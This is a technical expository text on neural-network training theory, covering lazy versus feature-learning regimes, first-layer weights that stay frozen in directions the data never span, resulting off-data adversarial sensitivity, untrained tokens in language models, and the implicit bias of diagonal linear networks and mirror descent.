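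Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended this analysis to deep networks. Their *maximal-update parameterization* sets the scale of each layer's initial weights and learning rate so that training changes every layer's activations as much as it can while remaining stable, however wide the network is. For one hidden layer, it corresponds to the third row. An infinitely wide network can therefore learn features, so we can't tell from width alone whether the kernel formula applies.

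Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, trained networks with three hidden layers of various widths $n$ to sort 10,000 images of clothing into two groups. They multiplied the output by $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$ and varied $\alpha$ over 11 orders of magnitude. Curves of the relative kernel change for different widths coincided when plotted against $\alpha\sqrt{n}$, so a wide network with a small $\alpha$ behaves like a narrower one with a larger $\alpha$. The kernel changed by about its own initial size where $\alpha\sqrt{n}$ was of order 1, and by progressively less as $\alpha\sqrt{n}$ increased. Because they measured the kernel on test images, their result isn't limited to training inputs.

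The balance between layers also matters. In the example with $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, the target of 2 gives $\kappa = 0.01$. Setting $a = b = 1$ gives the same initial output but raises $\kappa$ to 0.5. Xu and Ziyin solved a two-layer linear network exactly for training inputs that all lie along one direction, and found that a growing mismatch between the layers' initial scales and learning rates can make even a narrow network lazy. In other settings, a mismatch can promote feature learning instead, so a network with unbalanced layers still needs to be tested.

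Xu and Ziyin also state that such a network's output never changes in directions orthogonal to the data. Their equations show this only for the hidden units. In the first table, $w_2$ stays at 1, but $a$ doubles, so the output at $(0, 1)$ doubles too.

### Early results on image classifiers

If a network and its linearization reach very different accuracies, the network isn't lazy. Chizat and colleagues used this comparison on CIFAR-10 with widened versions of two standard convolutional networks, which they made lazy by multiplying the networks' output by ten million.

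| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-18, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The ordinary networks are clearly not in the lazy regime. The table is weaker evidence that kernel models generalize badly, because the lazy networks didn't fit their training images. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to very slow training along small singular values. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) reports the same problem in a linearized convolutional network that averages its features over the image before the last layer. After more than 10 million steps, its training accuracy was below 90 percent and its test accuracy was about 70 percent, worse than the exact solution with the infinite-width kernel.

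Architecture also affects which regime performs better. Geiger and colleagues found that fully connected networks usually had lower test error in the lazy regime on images of clothing, digits, letters and CIFAR-10 objects, while a convolutional network did better on CIFAR-10 when it learned features. Experiments by Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues in 2020 partly agree. Infinitely wide fully connected networks beat finite ones, but finite convolutional networks with averaging beat infinitely wide ones. They also found that weight decay and large learning rates break the match with the kernel even in wide networks, so a network that passes the tests with a small learning rate and no weight decay still needs testing with the settings its developer will use.

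Geiger and colleagues subtracted the initial function $f_0$ throughout, and Chizat and colleagues did so in their main convolutional experiments. This keeps $f_0$ from confounding the comparison, but those experiments therefore test only the correction, not whether an ordinary network retains $f_0$ where the formula predicts it should.

### Recent measurements on standard networks

A network's kernel might change early in training and then stabilize, in which case one could linearize the network around a later checkpoint instead of the initialization. Fort and colleagues proposed this in 2020. Zhou, Yang and colleagues tested it in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025), using standard image classifiers (ResNet-20, VGG-16 and LeNet) trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

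In their main example, the kernel changed quickly for about 2,000 steps, then kept changing more slowly. From any checkpoint in the slower phase, the kernel's distance from where it had been at that checkpoint rose and then leveled off, as if the kernel were moving around inside a narrow cone. To test whether this slower change mattered, they trained the network normally up to some step, then replaced it with its linearization and continued to step 10,000. Test accuracy was generally higher the later they switched, even well after step 2,000, so a late linearization still misses something useful. In another case they report, the kernel kept changing throughout training, with no separate phases. These networks are small by current standards, so the results don't settle how lazily a large language model trains.

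Another measure of richness, from Xu and Ziyin, is the alignment between neighboring layers, defined as $\|UW\|/(\|U\|\|W\|)$ for weight matrices $U$ and $W$. In their two-layer model with independent random weights, alignment stays near zero in a wide lazy network and grows in one that learns features. In a four-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST, it also grew during training, except when the initial weights were large. The measure requires only the weights, but it fails if the layers start out parallel, because they stay parallel while the network learns by changing their lengths. No single number has replaced direct comparison with the linearization. There is more reason to use several measures if, as some recent work argues, networks learn features in more than one way.

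### Whether kernel models can learn features

*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the fixed kernel rules out much of what makes networks useful. In the infinite-width kernel limit, training doesn't change the function each hidden unit computes, so a network could have a unit that detects cars only if it had one at initialization, which is extremely unlikely. The post concludes that such models can't benefit from pretraining either, since it leaves no new features for the next task to use.

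In the comments, the user johnswentworth accepted the theorem but doubted this reading of it, because features might be combinations of many units rather than single units, and a combination can change noticeably even if each unit changes by a vanishing amount. The post's author conceded that some combinations do change, such as the one that tracks the output, but argued that almost all others don't. The kernel stays fixed in any case, so later learning can't use the change to generalize differently.

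The second objection was that pretraining can still affect the result through the starting point, the $f_0$ term in the formula. The author accepted this and changed the claim from no transfer to "the minimal amount of transfer learning possible". Such transfer helps only if the old outputs are right for the new task, and it hurts if the new target's sign is flipped.

Suppose pretraining leaves a linear model with weights $(2, 2)$, the new task's correct weights are $(-2, -2)$, and the only new example is the input $(1, 0)$ with target $-2$. Fine-tuning changes the weights to $(-2, 2)$, so the model outputs 2 at $(0, 1)$, where the right answer is $-2$. Training from zero weights would give 0 there, which is closer. A model that had learned $x_1 + x_2$ as a feature, and retrained only the weight on that feature, would get both inputs right from the one example.

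The author also cited a study that compared ordinary training with the kernel solution at the same initial weights. The kernel solution was less accurate by 0.5 percent on MNIST, 13 percent on CIFAR and 18 percent on a subset of ImageNet, and the gap narrowed in wider networks but didn't close. These results moved johnswentworth moderately towards the post's view. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the post's title, because the theorem depends on the parameterization. In Yang's alternative limit, which the post mentions, infinitely wide networks do learn features.

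Fine-tuning moves a pretrained network within its tangent space only if the fine-tuning is lazy. To check whether it is, one can linearize the model at its pretrained weights, fine-tune both the original and the linearized model on the same examples, and compare their outputs on prompts unlike those examples.

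## First-layer weights that the training data never change

When the tangent features change during training, the kernel formula no longer gives the trained function, but some components of the network's weights can still keep exactly their initial values. If the first layer is *dense*, meaning that each unit has its own weight for every input coordinate, gradient descent never changes that layer's weights in off-data directions. This holds at any width and depth and in both regimes, and the proof is almost the same as for least squares.

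### The proof

Let $W$ be the matrix of first-layer weights, with one row per unit. The first layer computes $Wx$, and the rest of the network, with parameters $\theta$, turns this into the output:

$$f(x) = g_\theta(Wx) .$$

The function $g_\theta$ can contain any number of further layers of any kind. The loss depends on $W$ only through the vectors $z_i = Wx_i$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_i \delta_i\, x_i^\top , \qquad \delta_i = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} .$$

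Each row of this gradient is a linear combination of training inputs. If $v$ is orthogonal to all of them, multiplying the gradient by $v$ gives $\sum_i \delta_i\,(x_i \cdot v) = 0$. No step changes $Wv$, so $W_t v = W_0 v$ after $t$ steps.

In least squares, the update multiplied each training input by a single number, the model's error on it. Here it multiplies each input by a vector $\delta_i$ that depends on every weight in the network. All the complexity of feature learning enters the first layer through these vectors, but they multiply only training inputs. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, write the update in this form for any architecture after the first layer.

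As in least squares, the exceptions are weight decay, which shrinks the frozen part, and Adam, which can move it. A bias adds a constant to a unit's value and has its own gradient, so training can also change the unit's value at an off-data input even though $Wv$ stays the same.

A convolutional first layer usually has no frozen part. It applies each filter to every patch of an image, so the filter's gradient lies in the span of the patches. A 3-by-3 filter over three color channels has 27 weights, and a single photograph normally contains 27 linearly independent patches, which are enough to span the filter's whole weight space.

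The argument also applies to deeper dense layers, with each layer's inputs in place of $x_i$, but it is much less useful there. Those inputs are hidden activations, which change during training and, because they are nonlinear functions of the data, can span many more dimensions than the data do.

### Frozen weights with changing outputs

As in the linear model, we can split any input into a part $x_R$ in the span of the training inputs and an off-data part $x_N$. After training, the first layer computes

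$$W_t x = W_t x_R + W_0 x_N .$$

The second term is the same as in the untrained layer. Training can still change how the rest of the network transforms it. This is why the output of the earlier network $a(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$ changed at $(0, 1)$: training changed $a$, although $w_2$ stayed the same.

Even if all later weights are fixed, training can change the effect of a frozen weight in a ReLU unit, because the unit's trained weights help determine which inputs activate it. Suppose that the third coordinate is zero throughout the training data and that a unit starts with weights $(1, 0, 3)$. At the input $(1, 0, 0)$ the unit is active, and raising the third coordinate by 0.1 raises its output by 0.3. If training changes the first weight to $-1$, the third weight is still 3, but the unit is inactive at $(1, 0, 0)$, and raising the third coordinate has no effect until it exceeds $1/3$.

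### How sensitive the trained network stays

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier change its answer. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) attributes one kind to the frozen first-layer weights. In this kind, the alteration is orthogonal to all the data. It doesn't make the input any more like the other class, so a good classifier should ignore it.

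Their network has $d$ inputs and $m$ ReLU units:

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^m u_i \max(w_i \cdot x,\, 0) .$$

Each weight vector $w_i$ starts with independent Gaussian entries of variance $1/d$. The output weights $u_i$ are $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$ with random signs and stay fixed, so in the theory only the first layer is trained. Training uses logistic loss with full or mini-batch gradient descent. The training inputs lie in a subspace of dimension $d - \ell$, which leaves $\ell$ off-data dimensions.

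The gradient of the trained output with respect to the *input*, at a point $x_0$ in the data subspace, is the sum of $u_i w_i$ over the units active at $x_0$. The off-data part of this gradient is the sum of $u_i \hat{w}_i$ over the same units, where $\hat{w}_i$ is the off-data part of $w_i$.

Each $\hat{w}_i$ still has its random initial value. It also has no influence on which units are active at $x_0$, because $x_0$ has no off-data part and the $\hat{w}_i$ played no role in training. So if $k$ units are active, the sum consists of $k$ independent Gaussian vectors. Each has $\ell$ coordinates of variance $1/(md)$, which gives the sum an expected squared length of $k\ell/(md)$. Melamed and colleagues prove that the actual length is close to this. With a probability of at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$ for each bound,

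$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}} \;\le\; \text{length of the off-data gradient} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2k\ell}{md}} .$$

Suppose the input has 784 coordinates, the data lie in a 28-dimensional subspace, and half of the units are active. The gradient's off-data component then has a typical length of 0.69, with bounds of 0.49 and 0.98. An input whose coordinates are about 1 in size has a length of about 28. If the output there were 5 and the gradient stayed constant, moving the input by about 7 in the right off-data direction would bring the output to zero.

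This sensitivity is present before training, when the same formula holds with $k$ counting the units active at that time. Earlier work had found adversarial examples in random networks. The usual objection was that trained networks are no longer random, but this network's first-layer weights remain random in off-data directions.

A large gradient doesn't guarantee that a label will flip, because units can switch on or off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a direction that avoids this problem. If the classifier's answer at $x_0$ is positive, they add up the frozen parts $\hat{w}_i$ of all units with negative output weights and subtract those of all units with positive output weights. Moving the input along this sum raises the value of every unit in the first group, because the sum contains that unit's own frozen weights, and lowers the value of every unit in the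 second. If the answer is negative, the input moves the opposite way. Apart from its sign, the direction doesn't depend on $x_0$, so it can flip the label of any point in the data subspace, although the distance needed varies.

This theorem covers only narrow networks unless the data leave many dimensions unspanned. For $m$ hidden units and $d$ inputs, it requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$ off-data dimensions, so that the frozen parts of different units are nearly orthogonal. With 784 inputs and 756 off-data dimensions, the network can have at most three hidden units. A network with 100 units would need more than 64,000 off-data dimensions. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of their proof.

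The guaranteed distance is also long at this size. If a quarter of the units are active and have output weights of the opposing sign, it can be as much as 46 times the output, while the input has length 28. The guarantee becomes meaningful only as $d$ grows, because an input's length grows as $\sqrt{d}$ while the outputs nearest the decision boundary are only of order $\log^2 d$ when training practically stops. Training stops this early because the gradient of the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the outputs grow.

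### Smaller initial weights and regularization

One remedy suggested by the upper bound is to make the initial weights smaller. If their standard deviation is $\beta$ instead of $1/\sqrt{d}$, the bound becomes $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$. With $\beta = 1/(d\sqrt{2})$, the off-data gradient is at most $1/\sqrt{d}$, so an off-data change has to be about as long as the input to flip the label. For 784 inputs, this makes the initial weights about 40 times smaller than usual.

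$L_2$ regularization shrinks the frozen weights, as weight decay did in least squares. With coefficient $\lambda$ and step size $\eta$, it multiplies the original bound by $(1 - \eta\lambda)^T$ after $T$ steps. For $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, reducing the bound by a factor of 40 takes about 3,700 steps.

Melamed and colleagues first tested both remedies on two datasets small enough to plot, one with seven points on a line in two dimensions and the other with 25 points on a plane in three. With ordinary training, the decision boundary passed close to the data in the off-data direction. Smaller initial weights or regularization moved it much further away. In two dimensions they trained all the layers from PyTorch's default initialization, so the effect doesn't depend on a fixed output layer.

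They then trained a three-layer network, dividing only the first layer's initial weights by various factors, and attacked it at 200 random points, moving each point step by step until the network classified it differently. They used two datasets, one of random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784-dimensional space and one of MNIST digits projected onto the 32 directions in which the digits vary most.

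On both datasets, off-data attacks and attacks free to move in any direction needed larger changes to the input when the initial weights were smaller. The size of the change needed by attacks confined to the data subspace hardly differed. This is good evidence that the frozen weights cause the difference. If smaller initial weights had helped the network learn a better classifier overall, attacks within the data subspace should have become harder too.

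The projection matters, though, because unmodified images don't lie exactly in a small subspace. Melamed and colleagues report that 153 directions contain 95 percent of the variance in MNIST, and that 216 contain the same share in CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 coordinates. The training images still vary slightly in most of the remaining directions, so the weights there move slowly, as they do in the small-eigenvalue directions of least squares, instead of staying fixed.

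Curved data are harder still because the directions along the set can change from point to point, whereas in a flat subspace they are the same everywhere. A circle centered on the origin, for example, has only one direction along it at each point, but its points together span the whole plane. No first-layer weight is then frozen, so the proof, which relies on frozen weights, does not apply. Melamed and colleagues leave open the question of which curved sets, data distributions and networks allow a small change at right angles to the set to flip the label.

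### Training depends only on inner products

We can say more about inputs outside the span of the training data if the first layer's random initialization is also *isotropic*, meaning that rotating the weight vectors leaves their distribution unchanged. Independent Gaussian weights of equal variance are an example.

Suppose we apply the same rotation $R$ to every training and test input. Training from $W_0$ on the rotated inputs gives the same first-layer values, and so the same outputs, as training from $W_0R$ on the original ones. With an isotropic initialization, $W_0R$ is as likely as $W_0$, so the rotation doesn't change the distribution of outputs across random seeds. The same argument holds for reflections. Two datasets with the same inner products differ only by a rotation or reflection, so they give the same distribution of outputs.

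Wadia and colleagues conclude that the test predictions of a network trained by gradient descent depend on the labels and on the inputs' inner products with one another, but on no other property of the inputs. This holds for any loss and any later layers.

If a test input $x$ is orthogonal to every training input, its first-layer values stay at $W_0x$ during training. With Gaussian weights, these values are random, with variance that depends only on the length of $x$, and they are independent of everything training used. Any two such inputs of equal length therefore get the same distribution of predictions across seeds. A single trained network may put them in different classes, but only because of chance in the initial draw.

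The predictions can still shift during training. If every training label is positive, the later layers may learn to output a positive number for almost any input, including $x$. But they can't learn which off-data inputs should be positive.

For other test inputs, the first layer has its own version of the formula "initial function plus correction". Let $X$ again be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and $K = XX^\top$ the matrix of their inner products. Write $H_t$ for the first layer's values on all the training inputs after $t$ steps, with one column per input. If the training inputs are linearly independent, then

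$$W_t x = W_0 x + (H_t - H_0)\, K^{-1} X x .$$

In the lazy regime, the same kind of formula gave the whole trained function, and the targets determined the correction on the training inputs. Here the formula is exact in both regimes but covers only the first layer. $H_t$ depends on how all the layers train together, so the data don't determine it directly.

Wadia and colleagues tested the orthogonal case with *whitening*, a common preprocessing step that rescales data so that they vary equally in every direction they span. If a dataset has no more examples than input coordinates, whitening the training and test examples together makes them all orthogonal to one another. The theory then predicts that a network can fit its training set but can't do better than chance on the test set. Linear models and three-layer dense networks did perform at chance on CIFAR-10 in this situation.

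Whitening computed from the training examples alone left some overlap between the test and training inputs. The networks generalized, though less well than without whitening. For dense networks on CIFAR-10, a gap of about 20 percent remained even at the largest dataset size. Whitening also hurt a convolutional network, which the theorem doesn't cover, but it began to recover before the number of training examples reached the number of input coordinates.

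The symmetry argument assumes random initialization. A pretrained network's first layer has preferred directions, so the result of fine-tuning it can depend on more than inner products. The proof that weights stay fixed in directions the training data don't span still applies, because it doesn't assume random initialization.

### An input that is always off

Cognitive scientists argued about a version of this problem in the 1990s, when they debated *eliminative connectionism*, the view that networks of simple units can explain human thought without rules that operate on symbols. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) pointed out that people readily extend a rule to unfamiliar cases, and argued that the popular networks of the time couldn't learn to do so outside the space their training examples covered.

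One of his examples is a machine that turns 2 into 2, 4 into 4, 6 into 6 and 8 into 8. People asked what it does to 7 answer 7. But a function that copies even numbers and subtracts 1 from odd ones fits the examples equally well, and it turns 7 into 6.

The first-layer proof explains why a network might answer 6 when the numbers are written in binary. The last digit of every training input (0010, 0100, 0110 and 1000) is 0, so the weights leading out of the last input unit have zero gradient. Training the other weights does not change them, a property known as *training independence*.

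A linear network with four inputs and four outputs starts with all 16 weights at 0.1 and is trained by gradient descent on squared error to copy even binary numbers. It learns to copy the first three digits exactly and to output 0 for the last. The last input is 0 in every training example, so the four weights from it stay at 0.1. Given 0111 (7), the network outputs $(0.1, 1.1, 1.1, 0.1)$, which rounds to 0110 (6). Marcus (2003) describes the same pattern for 1111, where people expect 1111 back but some networks produce 1110.

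These networks can represent the copying rule. The linear network computes it if each input has a weight of 1 to its own output and 0 to the others. A network that started with those weights would get 7 right. Marcus's claim was specifically about learning, and he suggested that an architecture that implements operations on symbols might avoid the limit. In this small case, sharing weights is enough to avoid it. If one weight $c$ multiplies every digit, the training examples set $c$ to 1, and the network copies the last digit as well.

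Elman replied the same year in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*. He accepted that a network can't respond meaningfully to an input that was never active in training, but considered this appropriate because animals have the same limitation. Cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes fail to develop neurons that respond to horizontal edges. He argued that infants seem to do better in experiments because they have encountered the relevant features elsewhere, while a network usually has only the simulation's training data.

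His second point was about input encoding. Many of the disputed models had one input unit for each word, which makes all words orthogonal. If words share features instead, a new word overlaps with familiar ones, so more of its vector lies in the span of the training data.

Elman also thought that a different kind of generalization was more interesting, in which a familiar word appears in a new role. He trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in simple sentences, using a training set in which "boy" never occurred as a direct object. The network did not predict "boy" as a possible object of "talk to" after 5,000 training trials, but it did after 10,000, because "boy" shared other contexts with words such as "girl" in the training set. This doesn't conflict with the first-layer proof, since "boy" did occur in training and its weights had gradients.

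The proof shows that the weights from an unused input stay at their initial values under plain gradient descent. This contradicts one detail in Elman, who writes that they tend toward zero, so that the input stops affecting the network. Only weight decay or something similar would shrink them. If the input later turns on, it has little effect on a network whose weights have decayed, but it affects a network with frozen random weights in a way that nothing in the data has shaped.

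### Tokens that never occur in training

Language models today still give each vocabulary item its own input unit. A model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token, called its *input embedding*. This lookup is equivalent to applying a dense first layer to an input that has a 1 in the token's position and 0 everywhere else. The embedding of a token that never occurs in training therefore always has zero gradient, like the weight of an unused word in the earlier text classifier, and Adam doesn't change it either.

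Some tokens go unused in training because developers usually build the vocabulary from different text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for such tokens in the weights of openly available models. They note that the input embedding of an unused token either shrinks towards zero through weight decay or stays at its initial value, which is typically small. An input embedding with a small norm therefore suggests that the token rarely or never appeared in training.

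Each token $j$ also has an *output embedding* $e_j$ at the other end of the model, which training does change. To predict the next token, the model computes a final hidden vector $h$, gives each token the score $e_j \cdot h$, and converts the scores into probabilities $p_j$. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to $e_j$ is $p_j h$ for every token except the correct one, so each step moves those tokens' embeddings slightly in the direction of $-h$. A token that is never correct receives only updates of this kind.

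Training updates the output embeddings of all unused tokens in similar ways, so they move in a similar direction, away from the model's average output vector. Land and Bartolo used this to find more unused tokens. They averaged the output embeddings of known ones and measured the angle between this average and every other token's output embedding. Tokens for byte values that never occur in standard text encoding are convenient for computing the average.

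Counts of how often each token occurred in the first pass through the training data were available for one model, OLMo v1.7 with 7 billion parameters. The length of the input embedding and the distances between output embeddings both correlated strongly with these counts, for common tokens as well as rare ones. In most of the models examined, a separate cluster of tokens had values near zero on these measures.

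Some models use *tied* embeddings, where one matrix serves as both input and output embeddings. Training then changes even an unused token's input embedding, because the output gradient updates the same weights. For such models, Land and Bartolo relied on the shared direction alone. In *MUTANT*, Rana, Menezes and colleagues (2025) did the same for language models with 1 billion parameters and tied embeddings. They added dummy tokens that never occurred in training, averaged their embeddings and searched for real tokens near that average. They found far fewer with a vocabulary whose last tenth consisted of multi-word expressions than with one made entirely of word pieces.

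A developer who adds tokens to a pretrained model has to choose their initial embeddings. When Rana and colleagues replaced an existing model's vocabulary, they set each new token's initial embedding to the average of the embeddings of the pieces the old vocabulary split it into. In a model with input embeddings separate from its output embeddings and no weight decay, a new token that never appeared in later training would keep that average.

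## What diagonal networks preserve when they learn features

The proof that first-layer weights stay fixed in directions the training data do not span requires a dense first layer. In a *diagonal linear network*, each hidden unit connects to only one input coordinate, and training can change the weights in those directions. However, a transformed version of the weights still has a component that training does not change.

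The network has two parameters, $u_j$ and $v_j$, for each input coordinate $j$. It outputs $b \cdot x$, where the *effective weights* are

$$b_j = u_j^2 - v_j^2 .$$

A diagonal network with effective weights $u_j^2 - v_j^2$ can compute the same functions as linear regression. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied this network because it is simple enough to solve exactly but has both a lazy and a feature-learning regime. Each square stands for a path through two layers whose input and output weights are equal. The subtraction allows negative effective weights. It also lets the network start from the zero function, as antisymmetric initialization does, if every $u_j$ and $v_j$ starts at the same value $a$.

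### The preserved quantity

Let $g = \sum_i (b \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$ be the gradient of the least-squares loss with respect to $b$. If gradient descent takes very small steps, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{du_j}{dt} = -2 g_j u_j, \qquad \frac{dv_j}{dt} = 2 g_j v_j, \qquad \frac{db_j}{dt} = -4\,(u_j^2 + v_j^2)\, g_j .$$

The vector $g$ is a combination of training inputs, as in least squares. But the factor $u_j^2 + v_j^2$ can differ between coordinates, so the change in $b$ generally isn't one, and $b$ can leave the row space.

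Let $G$ be the integral of $g$ over training time, which always lies in the row space. The first two equations have the solutions $u_j = a e^{-2G_j}$ and $v_j = a e^{2G_j}$, so $b_j = -2a^2 \sinh(4G_j)$. Inverting this gives

$$\operatorname{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{b_j}{2a^2}\right) = -4 G_j .$$

The vector of transformed weights on the left therefore stays in the row space throughout training, and its null-space component keeps its initial value of zero.

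Suppose the only training input is $(1, 2)$, with target 2. The row space consists of the multiples of $(1, 2)$, so the second transformed weight is always twice the first. This relation and the condition $b_1 + 2b_2 = 2$ determine the trained weights for any $a$.

| Initial value $a$ | Trained effective weights | Output at (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| very large | (0.4, 0.8) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.394, 0.803) | −0.015 |
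| 0.3 | (0.253, 0.873) | −0.37 |
| 0.1 | (0.097, 0.952) | −0.76 |
| 0.01 | (0.010, 0.995) | −0.98 |
| approaching 0 | (0, 1) | −1 |

All these networks start from the same zero function and fit the same example, but their outputs differ at $(2, -1)$, which is orthogonal to the training input. In linear least squares, the initial function and the data would fix that output at 0. Here the output also depends on the initial scale.

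The difference arises because the parameters grow by multiplication. With $a = 0.1$, both $u_1^2$ and $u_2^2$ start at 0.01. The second input coordinate is twice as large, so by the time $u_1^2$ has grown about tenfold, $u_2^2$ has grown almost a hundredfold. With $a = 10$, the squares start at 100 and change by less than 1 percent, so their growth is nearly additive and the network is lazy. The laziness criterion $\kappa$ is $0.2/a^2$ in this example.

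The tangent kernel, $4\sum_j (u_j^2 + v_j^2)\,x_j x'_j$, shows the same thing. It starts as $8a^2$ times the ordinary inner product, so it is initially zero between the inputs $(1, 2)$ and $(2, -1)$. With $a = 0.1$, training multiplies the first coordinate's contribution by about 5 and the second's by about 48, which brings the kernel value to −6.8.

This effect would not appear with the training input $(1, 1)$, because the two effective weights would stay equal by symmetry and the output at $(1, -1)$ would remain zero for every $a$.

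If input coordinate $j$ is zero in every training example, $G_j$ is always zero, so $u_j$ and $v_j$ never change and the effective weight $b_j$ stays exactly at its initial value in both regimes. The network's response to that coordinate stays fixed too, because the diagonal network has no weight shared across coordinates, like the $a$ in $a(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$.

### Starting from a nonzero function

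If $u_j$ and $v_j$ start at different values, training preserves the null-space component of $\operatorname{arcsinh}(b_j / 2m_j)$, where $m_j$ is the product of the two initial values. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) covers this case for positive initial values and proves that training converges to an interpolating solution, which Woodworth and colleagues had assumed.

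Suppose the example starts from $u = (0.2, 0.1)$ and $v = (0.05, 0.1)$. Both products are still 0.01, so the transformation is the same as for $a = 0.1$, but the initial output at $(2, -1)$ is now 0.075 instead of 0. Training ends at effective weights of about $(0.362, 0.819)$, which give an output there of −0.10 instead of −0.76. Changing the initial output by 0.075 has therefore changed the trained output by 0.66, almost nine times as much. In an ordinary linear model, the output there would have stayed at 0.075 throughout training.

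### The distance that training minimizes

In least squares, a frozen null-space component meant that training ended at the interpolating solution nearest the start. The same is true here, with a different measure of distance. Consider the function

$$Q_a(b) = \sum_j \left[\,2a^2 - \sqrt{4a^4 + b_j^2} + b_j \operatorname{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{b_j}{2a^2}\right)\right],$$

whose gradient is the vector of transformed weights. At the end of training this gradient lies in the row space, so a small move along the null space doesn't change $Q_a$ to first order. Since $Q_a$ is strictly convex, the trained weights must be its unique minimum among the interpolating solutions. For $a = 0.1$, its value is 3.82 at $(0.4, 0.8)$, 3.63 at $(0, 1)$ and 3.55 at the trained weights.

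When $a$ is large, $Q_a$ is approximately the squared length of $b$ divided by $4a^2$, so training finds the minimum-norm solution. As $a$ approaches zero, $Q_a$ becomes proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, or $\ell_1$ norm. Minimizing this sum favors *sparse* solutions, in which many weights are zero. In the example, the sum is 1.2 for $(0.4, 0.8)$ and 1 for $(0, 1)$.

*Mirror descent* is a family of algorithms that work this way by design. The user picks a strictly convex function $\psi$, called the potential, and applies each gradient step to $\nabla\psi(w)$ instead of to the weights $w$:

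$$\nabla\psi(w_{k+1}) = \nabla\psi(w_k) - \eta\,\nabla L(w_k) .$$

For a linear model, $\nabla\psi(w)$ can then move only within the row space. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, prove that if the algorithm reaches an interpolating solution, it is the one with the smallest *Bregman divergence* from the start,

$$D_\psi(w, w_0) = \psi(w) - \psi(w_0) - \nabla\psi(w_0) \cdot (w - w_0) ,$$

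which measures how far $\psi$ at $w$ lies above its tangent plane at $w_0$. If $\psi$ is half the squared length, the divergence is half the squared distance, and we recover the result for gradient descent. A diagonal network trained by ordinary gradient descent with tiny steps performs mirror descent on $b$ with the potential $Q_a$. Its developer has chosen a distance, perhaps without realizing it, by choosing the parameterization and the initial scale.

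Azizan and Hassibi (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent*, extend the result to training on one example at a time and prove convergence for small enough steps. They show that for every interpolating solution $w$, the divergence $D_\psi(w, w_0)$ equals $D_\psi(w, w_T)$ plus a sum over the first $T$ steps that is the same for all such $w$. The same solution therefore minimizes both divergences. In the limit, $w_T$ is an interpolating solution with zero divergence from itself, so training converges to the solution with the smallest divergence from $w_0$. With a potential close to the $\ell_1$ norm, the algorithm recovered the true weights in about 10,000 steps on a problem with 50 measurements and 100 unknown weights, 10 of them nonzero.

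The result fails under some common changes to the algorithm. Gunasekar and colleagues give an example, also with training input $(1, 2)$, in which applying momentum to $w$ rather than to $\nabla\psi(w)$ leads to a different solution, even if only one step uses momentum. In a diagonal network, the step size matters too, because a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the product $u_j v_j$ by $1 - 4\eta^2 g_j^2$, whereas infinitely small steps would leave it at $a^2$. Larger steps therefore act somewhat like a smaller initialization, and the size of this effect differs between coordinates. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) treats such training as mirror descent with a perturbation of order $\eta^2$ at each step.

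### How small the initial weights must be

Woodworth and colleagues show that the $\ell_1$ limit can be harder to reach than the $\ell_2$ limit. An initial value proportional to $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ is enough to bring the squared length of $b$ within a fraction $\epsilon$ of its minimum, but getting equally close to the smallest $\ell_1$ norm can require an initial value exponentially small in $1/\epsilon$.

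The first example approached its limit quickly as $a$ shrank because one input coordinate was twice the other. Suppose instead that the training input is $(1, 1.1)$ with target 1.1, so that the small-scale limit is again $(0, 1)$. Starting from $a = 0.01$, training ends at $(0.32, 0.71)$. Even $a = 0.000001$ gives only $(0.08, 0.93)$, and weights this small also slow training.

Depth makes the sparse limit easier to reach. Woodworth and colleagues also analyze $b_j = u_j^D - v_j^D$ for $D \ge 3$ and find the same two limits, but the sparse one now requires only a polynomially small initial scale. In the first example, a network with $D = 3$ and $a^3 = 0.01$ outputs −0.90 at $(2, -1)$, compared with −0.76 for $D = 2$ and $a^2 = 0.01$.

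Woodworth and colleagues show that gradient descent doesn't find the interpolating solution nearest to the start in the space of $u$ and $v$, although the two solutions agree in both limits. For $a = 0.1$, the nearest solution has effective weights of about $(0.028, 0.986)$ and outputs −0.93 at $(2, -1)$, while the solution gradient descent finds outputs −0.76.

Small initial weights help if the correct weights are sparse. For a target that depends on $r$ of $d$ random inputs, the number of examples needed to predict well is proportional to $r \log d$ for the $\ell_1$ solution and to $d$ for the minimum-norm solution.

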